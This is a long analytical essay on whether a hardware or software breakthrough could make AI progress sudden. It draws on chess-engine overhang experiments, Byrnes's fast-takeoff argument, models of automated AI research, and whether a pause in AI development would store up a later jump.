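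This argument is weaker when the obstacle is budgets. Suppose a valuable AI system would take a training run costing $500 billion, and nobody is willing to spend more than $100 billion. A tenfold fall in the cost of computing would cut the price to $50 billion, and several developers could suddenly afford it. Without that fall, performance per dollar growing at 49% a year would bring the cost down to $100 billion in about four years, or in about one year if algorithms also improved 3-fold a year. The fall in hardware cost would therefore determine when the threshold was crossed, but usefulness would jump either way.

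AI Impacts also doubts that human ability is a single threshold. People differ widely in skill, and machines overtake them at different times on different tasks. Price matters as well as skill. If AI could already do every task in a business, at costs spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from a hundredth of human cost to a hundred times human cost, a tenfold fall in the cost of running AI would make it the cheaper choice for another quarter of the tasks. That could greatly change how businesses use AI, although no system would have become more capable. It could happen only if AI were already able to do many tasks but too expensive to use for them. If its main weakness were unreliability, cheaper computing would make much less difference.

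### Methods waiting for the right hardware

New hardware could also make an impractical method practical. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, even when other ideas are better. Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989, but CPUs ran them slowly. The networks became widely accepted only about three decades later, after researchers had moved to GPUs, which were built for video games.

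One of her comparisons shows a large fall in the number of processors needed for a task, though most of it probably did not come from replacing CPUs with GPUs. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later other researchers did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. In Raina and colleagues' tests, a GPU was at most 72 times as fast as a two-core CPU, so four GPUs would replace fewer than 600 cores. That leaves a factor of nearly 30, which newer GPUs, better software and less communication between machines might explain.

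If a better method already exists but runs poorly on current chips, new hardware that suits it could improve AI performance by much more than the hardware's ratings imply. The calculation at the start of this section would then understate the jump, because it only considers how well new hardware runs existing methods. Hooker gives capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, as a possible case. They run reasonably well on CPUs but poorly on chips specialised for matrix multiplication.

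There are two reasons to doubt that this would be sudden. First, a revived method has to catch up with rivals that researchers have spent years improving, as neural networks did after they moved to GPUs. Second, chip companies design mainly for methods that customers already use. Hooker notes that new hardware is commercially worthwhile only if its use will last more than about three years, which makes matrix multiplication a safe choice to design for. She therefore expects specialised chips to make it more expensive to try unusual ideas. A surprise is more likely to come from hardware built for another purpose, as the GPU was.

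Hooker's argument is hard to test because, as she acknowledges, it is difficult to know whether a neglected idea would have succeeded on other hardware. The history of neural networks shows that unsuitable hardware can delay a good method for a long time, but we can't infer from it how many good methods are still being held back.

### If one developer had the chips to itself

A jump might also happen at one company instead of across the industry. A developer with sole access to a chip ten times as cost-effective could train a model with ten times the compute for the same money. That would put it about 1.4 years ahead of equally well-funded rivals in training compute.

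Google's TPU v6e is a partial example. In the third quarter of 2024, it gave Google 5.5 times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold, but Google bought only about $170 million of them. A year later Google was buying $3 billion a quarter, but its advantage had fallen to 2.6-fold because the rest of the market was moving to Blackwell. At the current growth in training compute, a 2.6-fold advantage is worth about seven months. (These figures, calculated from Epoch AI's data, flatter Google because they price its chips at cost.)

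Google rents its TPUs to other companies and has begun selling them, so others also benefit from them. A company with much better chips has a strong incentive to rent or sell them, although it might hold them back if it thought leading in AI was worth more than the revenue. Cheap in-house chips had not put Google clearly ahead by September 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the three highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

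Rivals can also compensate by buying more ordinary hardware. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top laboratories, so a well-funded rival has room to expand. But matching a tenfold advantage this way would take ten times the money, which a rival already close to its spending limit could not afford.

The most extreme case is a government project with a huge budget and exclusive hardware. If today's largest training run costs about $1 billion, a project that spent $300 billion on chips ten times as cost-effective could use about 3,000 times as much compute. That equals five years of growth in training compute, or about three years of growth in effective compute. Both are well short of ten years, but ten years is only a convention for comparing technologies, and a three-year lead could matter enormously to a competitor if AI were close to being able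 to automate research.

### Weaker systems come first

Christiano (2018) gives a general reason to expect gradual change in *Takeoff speeds*. It is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build slightly worse AI first. That system will already have changed the economy, leaving less for the better one to transform.

The same reasoning applies to new chips. Before a developer finishes a much larger model on new chips, the developer and its rivals can use the chips to run existing models more cheaply. AI Impacts compares this with software such as an audio player, which a company can copy onto millions of machines as soon as the program is written. The world doesn't change suddenly, because each copy replaces a program that was only a little worse. Easy copying can amplify a jump with another cause, but it's hard to see how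 it could start one.

A sudden hardware gain could weaken this pattern by letting a developer skip intermediate models. But a developer that used ten times the compute in its next training run would skip only 17 months of ordinary growth. Skipping a thousandfold increase would be much more serious, but the chips that might bring gains that large are each built to run a single model, so they could not train the next one.

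AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a large discontinuity in AI convincing, though it called the matter an open question. Its main reason was that such jumps are rare in technology, so anyone predicting one has to show why AI would be different. AI Impacts published its review in February 2018 and last updated it in May 2020, before most of the growth in language models. It planned a separate section on sudden changes in hardware, but that section is still missing, so its conclusion applies better to the general arguments about brains and thresholds than to a sudden fall in chip prices.

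### Training, copies and speed

A hardware breakthrough could let developers train models with more compute, run more copies of a model, or run each copy faster, and it could bring some of these gains without the others.

Training compute is harder to increase suddenly than the number of copies of a model or the speed at which they run. Increasing it requires large numbers of programmable chips with fast connections between them, and then months of training to produce a better model. Running more copies requires only chips that can run an existing model. Increasing speed is easier still, because a company can offer a very fast service to a few customers with a small supply of special chips. Taalas's one-model chip already runs a small language model very fast, if the company's figures are right.

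Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows why copies and speed can respond differently to the same improvement. It models a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips serving a language model with a trillion parameters. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. With B users at once, and before any correction for real-world delays, the time to answer all of them is

time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

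The first term is the time for arithmetic and the second is the time for moving data. The chips can do both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

With 2,000 users, arithmetic takes 3 seconds and moving data takes about 1.9 seconds. If arithmetic became ten times as fast, the rack would finish in 1.9 seconds and produce only 1.6 times as many tokens per second. Even with many more users, the gain could not exceed threefold. A single user would notice no difference, because moving data takes 869 milliseconds and arithmetic takes less than 2 milliseconds.

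Faster memory would help that user more, but not in proportion to its speed. When Epoch AI fitted its model to real measurements, it found that memory worked at about 30% of its rated speed and that each token took an extra 5 milliseconds for communication and other overheads. At those rates, a single user would wait about 8 seconds for 1,000 tokens, and memory ten times as fast would cut the wait only to a little over 5 seconds.

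Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a given model grows 3.4-fold a year. If new hardware improved everything tenfold at once, the number of copies the world could run would immediately rise by as much as it normally would in 1.9 years. Customers would probably find uses for the extra copies, since demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year by Epoch AI's rough measures.

Running more copies of a model does not make each copy more capable, but cheaper inference can raise scores without new training, because developers can let reasoning models work longer on each problem. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks has risen, and a tenfold fall in running costs would offset between ten months and two years of that rise. This is probably the fastest way for cheaper hardware to affect AI, since developers could run existing models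 on the new chips the day they arrived. The gain would be limited to problems where more reasoning helps.

### Sudden gains in single skills

Scores on single tasks jump more easily than other measures, and can do so even when hardware improves gradually. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. A forecaster who looked only at the smaller models' scores would have seen no sign of the change.

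Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. If an arithmetic test gives credit only for completely correct answers, an answer with one wrong digit scores zero. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, performance improved much more smoothly with scale.

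Suppose, for example, that a task has 20 steps, a single mistake ruins the result, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the chance of a mistake at each step.

| Training compute | Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 12% |
| 100 | 5% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 60% |

The model improves steadily at individual steps, but its success rate on the whole task rises from almost zero to more than a third after two tenfold increases. If a hardware breakthrough delivered both increases at once, the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

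The choice of metric explains why the score jumps, but the jump can still be important. A customer who needs a working program gets little from one that is 95% correct, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. Forecasters can prepare by measuring the individual steps, which improve before the final score does. They could then estimate how much a sudden increase in compute would raise that score.

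Jumps in different skills also tend to average out. A tenfold step might raise the score on one task from 12% to 36% while barely changing the score on another that the model already does well or still cannot do at all. An index that combines many tasks would rise more smoothly, unless the same weakness held back many important skills and they all improved once the model overcame it.

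## Could existing hardware make a software breakthrough sudden?

A software breakthrough could have sudden effects if the chips needed to exploit it already existed. The most likely result is many copies of the new system, because developers can move chips from one program to another. A sudden jump in the best system's abilities is less likely, because it would require a very large discovery that nobody had partly made before. In chess, the hardware was ready about ten years before the software, but programs improved gradually.

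### What "hardware overhang" means

People use the phrase "hardware overhang" in at least three ways. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software for them. The first such system would then soon have many copies. If the software came before there was that much hardware, powerful AI would start out expensive and rare.

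Training a model takes far more chips than running it, so a developer has this kind of overhang whenever a training run ends. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI used about 10,000 GPUs to train GPT-4 and that one copy could run on about eight. On those figures, the training cluster could run about 1,250 copies. The ratio grows with model size, because a model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run.

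A second meaning concerns training. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* suggests that if the phrase must have a single definition, it should be how much developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. They currently have fairly little room to do this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100 equivalents. Running all of them at a third of their peak speed for 100 days would perform about 6 × 10²⁸ operations, 60 times as many as one of today's largest training runs. At the current growth rate of fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach that size in two and a half years.

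No single developer could use all those chips, because they belong to many owners. Colossus 2, the largest known site, would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, or less than a year's growth. A developer that wanted much more computing power in one place would need years to build it.

The third meaning is that better algorithms could do far more with existing machines. When the post's author asked friends to define the phrase, they most often said that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author considers this definition useless, because with good enough methods very little hardware would be enough. Commenters replied that the concept becomes useful if we ask how likely researchers are to find such methods, and whether those methods are only an insight or two away.

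According to one of those commenters, Nick Bostrom used the phrase in *Superintelligence* (2014) when discussing how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses it similarly, listing abundant hardware as one of three routes to a very fast takeoff, alongside AI that designs faster hardware and AI that writes better software. Later writers also applied the phrase to the period before human-level AI, which is partly why its meaning is now so unclear.

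### A modern chess program on a 1994 computer

In 2020 the LessWrong user hippke measured how well a modern chess program, Stockfish 8, would have played on old computers. Its rating was about 3,400 Elo on modern hardware and would still have been about 3,000 on a typical PC chip of 1997. Kasparov's rating was 2,795 when he lost to Deep Blue that year. hippke estimated that Stockfish would have matched him on a 100 MHz 486, a PC chip already on sale in 1994.

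Halving a program's thinking time has much the same effect as halving the speed of its machine, so hippke could run the experiment without old computers. Stockfish played many games against a copy of itself that had half as long to think, and then hippke halved both times and repeated the test. Each match showed how many rating points Stockfish lost from the latest halving.

The last step was to match each level of computing to a year, using published speeds for the program on different chips. The program examined about 1,000 positions a second on a 1989 chip, 127,000 on a 1999 chip, and about 71 million on a 2021 chip. hippke repeated the work more carefully in 2021 and got somewhat different numbers but a similar overall result.

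hippke put the overhang at about ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude of computing. Stockfish 8 actually came out in 2016, 22 years after the 1994 machine was available. The ten years presumably run from 1994 to the mid-2000s, when ordinary PC programs of the day reached Kasparov's level.

Extra hardware helps a program much less when the program already has plenty. In a similar test of another program, Houdini 3, doubling the positions per move from 2,000 to 4,000 added 303 rating points, while doubling them from 2 million to 4 million added 79. A software breakthrough would therefore gain most from existing hardware if its first version ran on very little.

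This overhang lasted for years without causing a jump. PC chess programs improved at roughly their usual pace as they passed Kasparov's level, because programmers found the better methods one at a time.

### An old chess program on a new computer

Paul Christiano wanted to see the reverse test too. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, he offered up to $10,000 for experiments that would separate three causes of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The third can distort the comparison because programmers design modern programs to play well on fast machines. An old program may need an enormous amount of computing to match a modern one on a fast machine, even if the modern one has a much smaller advantage on slow machines.

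hippke took up the challenge in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. The first attempt matched modern Stockfish against Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which shows that it was worse but not by how much.

In a second attempt, hippke compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing to play as well as the newer one. Good desktop processors had become about 8 times as fast in those years, and giving the older version 8 times as much computing closed 30% to 50% of the rating gap, depending on the rating list. hippke concluded that algorithms accounted for 50% to 70% of the progress and hardware for the rest.

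That calculation seems to treat the rating gap as the total progress, although the two versions' ratings assume equal hardware. Counting doublings is simpler. Software contributed five and hardware three, so software's share was about 63%, which is within hippke's range. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the result might differ with more time to think.

Commenters on Christiano's post raised a more serious problem. The strongest programs now use neural networks, which developers train on huge numbers of games. A 1990s PC might have run such a program, but it could not have trained the network. A programmer in 1994 therefore had less usable spare hardware than a test of the finished program suggests. The problem applies only partly to Stockfish 8, which had no neural network to train, but its developers could test and tune it on modern computers.

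hippke replied that the neural-network program Leela gains slightly more than traditional programs from extra computing but copes worse with very little. If other neural networks behave the same way, old hardware offers them a smaller overhang.

Progress in chess may also have been unusually smooth. Another commenter pointed out that researchers study chess because it has a long and consistent record, and problems with such records tend to be ones where progress was slow and steady. For some other computing problems, the commenter said, a single paper has cut the computation needed by 20 orders of magnitude.

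### A new kind of AI on existing chips

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the most detailed recent argument that a breakthrough could cause a jump. Steven Byrnes thinks language models will never be able to do things like start and run a billion-dollar company without help, but he expects that a different learning method, closer to the brain's, will. His evidence that such a method exists is the brain, whose design is simple enough to fit in the genome and lets people learn skills, such as computer programming, that their distant ancestors never needed.

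Byrnes guesses that a human-level system of this kind would run on one gaming GPU, and that a developer could also train it on one. Training it would take about 1,000 times less computation than developers used to train language models in 2022. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since then, so the system would need roughly 600,000 times less than the largest runs use today. A method that matched today's best models with that little compute, and kept its advantage at larger scales, would be equivalent to nearly five years of growth in effective compute. Byrnes expects the system to be much more capable than those models.

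Because training would need so little, large data centres would matter mainly for running copies. Byrnes expects there to be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems by the time somebody finds the method. That is plausible if each system needs only one GPU. Manufacturers were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026).

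Byrnes also thinks that once the new method first looks relevant, it would take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at essentially everything. His high estimate for how long this would take is two years. At the low end, a single training run could be enough.

His reason is that language models learn by imitating human text, so they become useful early but find it hard to go beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. Most of the difficulty would come before it could do anything impressive, and whatever let it reach human level would soon take it further.

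The weakest part of the argument is the computing requirement, which rests on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes. He concedes that people rarely overlook a very profitable breakthrough for years, though he offers a few examples, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. But companies weren't spending billions of dollars to find those. Byrnes replies that a simple answer can take a long time to find even when many people are looking for it, as sometimes happens in mathematics.

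### Would weaker versions use the chips first?

Christiano's argument that slightly worse systems come first can be used to answer Byrnes. Somebody would probably build a crude version of the new method before anyone fully understood it, and make up for its faults with more chips, greater speed or more copies. Companies would then already be competing for hardware to run the crude version when the full method arrived.

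Byrnes replies that progress is gradual only if something holds the early versions back. If extra chips and copies are easy to add, a shortage of them can't be what slows progress. Some other obstacle would have to let the method do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* points to chess and Go, where programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. Byrnes had cited AlphaZero, a program that taught itself those games, as a system that went quickly from skilled human play to far beyond it. The commenter estimates that this step took 30 to 300 times as much computing.

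Whether that would slow anyone down depends on how much computing power the new method needs at first. If it reached human level on one gaming GPU, a developer could easily get 300. If it needed a large data centre, a 300-fold increase would take more than three years at the current growth rate of training compute. Byrnes's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his estimate of the computing requirement, which nobody can test until the method exists.

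The Transformer's history provides some evidence that a software breakthrough could cause a sudden jump. Its advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale, but the gain came gradually because developers took years to reach large training runs. If they discovered a similar method today, they could move from small experiments to a full-sized data centre almost at once, and the result might be much better than the experiments had suggested.

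### Millions of AI researchers

Existing hardware could also make progress much faster without a new kind of AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if AI could do the work of expert AI researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's current computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands.

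These systems could design better software, which would run on the same chips and make the next generation of AI researchers more productive. Progress would keep accelerating only if this extra research effort outweighed the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Economists measure this balance with a number called r, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

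The researchers would need chips for experiments as well as for thinking, and a shortage could limit their progress. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause such an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It isn't clear that experiments would have to grow this way, because researchers can sometimes predict large-scale results from small ones. Even in the fast case, progress would accelerate rapidly over many months, with each generation of software building on the last.

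### Would a pause store up a jump?

Some people oppose a pause in AI development because hardware would keep improving in the meantime. They argue that when the pause ended, developers could immediately train much larger models, and society would have less time to adapt than if progress had been steady.

AI Impacts describes two extreme possibilities for what happens after a pause. Developers might catch up completely with where they would have been, or they might resume at the old rate, so that a five-year pause delays progress by five years. The outcome would probably fall between these extremes, depending partly on how much developers learn from each training run. If a company in 2018 had done a training run as large as GPT-4's, the result might have been much worse than GPT-4, because nobody had yet learned from the smaller models in between.

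It also depends on what continues during the pause. The table gives a rough calculation for a five-year pause, using the growth rates for price-performance, chip sales and training compute from earlier sections. It does not account for improvements in algorithms.

| What continues for five years | Compute available for the next training run | Equivalent growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1× | None |
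| Chips improve 49% a year, budgets stay the same | 7× | 1.2 years |
| The stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year | 98× | 2.8 years |
| Training compute grows as if there were no pause | 3,125× | 5 years |

The third row is closest to a rule that limits training but lets companies keep buying chips to serve customers. A developer could switch its chips to training when the rule ended. A broader ban would make AI chips less profitable, so companies would buy fewer of them and manufacturers would have less reason to improve them.

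AI Impacts adds that a pause would interrupt things that help AI progress, including revenue from new models, investment, better research tools and the recruitment of talented people. Progress is therefore unlikely to catch up completely after a pause. A sudden repeal, perhaps because a court struck the rule down or a foreign rival pulled ahead, would allow a larger jump than a limit that rises gradually.

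Some supporters of a pause say that a proper pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and last until there was a consensus on safety. Such a pause would largely remove the problem, but it is a much more ambitious policy than a limit on training.

### Precedents in other technologies

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for technologies that had paused for an outside reason and then caught up because something they depended on had kept improving. He examined several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example.

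The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War began, and did not properly resume until 1963. Records then rose very quickly for two years because drivers had started using jet engines developed for aircraft, but they did not quite return to the old trend, and another pause followed. Few people had spent much money on the record, and Heninger suggests that somebody would have put a jet engine in a car earlier if the record had mattered more.

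Optical cables and particle accelerators had also improved quickly after flat periods. In those cases, technical problems within the technology itself caused the delay, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a government lifts a ban. American Prohibition was a ban that ended, but Heninger couldn't find the price data needed to test it.

He suggests several reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely. In 1974, for example, biologists paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then replaced the ban with strict guidelines. Investors and skilled workers may also leave a field during a ban and be slow to return. Progress in the input may also slow, which seems especially likely for AI because it is a major market for GPUs and the only market for TPUs.

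One commenter suggested the US Navy as a counterexample. Treaties restricted warship building between the world wars, while aircraft kept improving. By the commenter's count, American aircraft-carrier strength grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger looked at figures for total naval tonnage and found a possible catch-up for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A writer on naval history then persuaded him that the figures were too unreliable to use.

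The war also explains the shipbuilding more simply, since the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan. The case is weak evidence that a pause stores up progress. But rivalry between countries might also end a pause in AI, and governments could then spend heavily to make up for lost time.

A reader of AI Impacts' blog objected that AI may differ from Heninger's examples. The reader argued that most technologies depend mainly on research into them, which stops during a pause, while AI may depend mainly on computing, which keeps getting cheaper. The objection is reasonable, but cheaper chips alone would provide only the sevenfold gain in the table. A larger jump would require companies to keep buying chips during the pause or sharply raise their budgets after it.

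### Racing to use up the overhang

Others have gone further and argued that developers should build advanced AI as quickly as possible. The first powerful systems would then need most of the world's chips, so nobody could suddenly run thousands of copies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made this argument in 2023.

In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument for racing ahead. They argue that an AI that needed a large share of the world's chips might still discover algorithms that let thousands of smarter systems run on the same hardware. They see plenty of room for efficiency to improve, because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. And if training takes most of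 the hardware, those chips become free to run copies of the AI as soon as training ends.

These replies are strong because racing reduces only the number of chips that exist when powerful AI arrives, and doesn't remove either kind of overhang. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that making AI safe takes years of work that can't be done all at once, and racing leaves less time for it.

They add that Altman later rushed to build far more computing hardware, which would increase the overhang he had warned about. This is a good reason to doubt how much the argument influenced OpenAI's decisions, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

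*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that cheap hardware is also worrying because it might let small teams build superintelligence. The paper suggests that large, well-funded developers could invest heavily in hardware so that one of them builds it first, but acknowledges that this might speed up AI development and leave less time to make AI safe.

### Idle or scarce compute in 2026

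The newsletter Second Thoughts uses "overhang" more broadly, to describe the situation before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Chip factories could switch from other products to AI chips, huge amounts of text were available for training, and most office work already took place on computers. The newsletter reports that AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022 and that it doubles every seven months. Doubling at that rate would give less than a 200-fold increase by May 2026, so either growth was much faster at first or the 1,000-fold figure is too high.

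By 2026, computing power was scarce. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes how heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models complained in late March that they were reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Demand for tokens was outgrowing supply, and rental prices for older chips were rising. Second Thoughts attributes the shortage mainly to AI agents, which can work for hours on a single request. It predicts that spare manufacturing capacity will run out over the next few years, as AI takes up most of the world's production of advanced chips.

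A hardware overhang can exist even when chips are scarce, because chips already in use can be switched to a better program as easily as idle ones. A developer that discovered a much better method could move its own chips from serving customers to running the new system. An outsider would have to rent chips at high prices, which makes a sudden breakthrough by a small team harder unless the method needs very little hardware, as Byrnes expects it will.

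The shortage also matters to the debate about slowing AI development. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to prepare ways to slow automated AI research. For example, governments could limit how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. Such a limit would also prevent sudden catch-up after a pause, if governments kept it in force. Without a limit, developers would probably use the chips freed by a pause in training to serve waiting customers. They would then have to give up some of that revenue to start a much larger training run when the pause ended.
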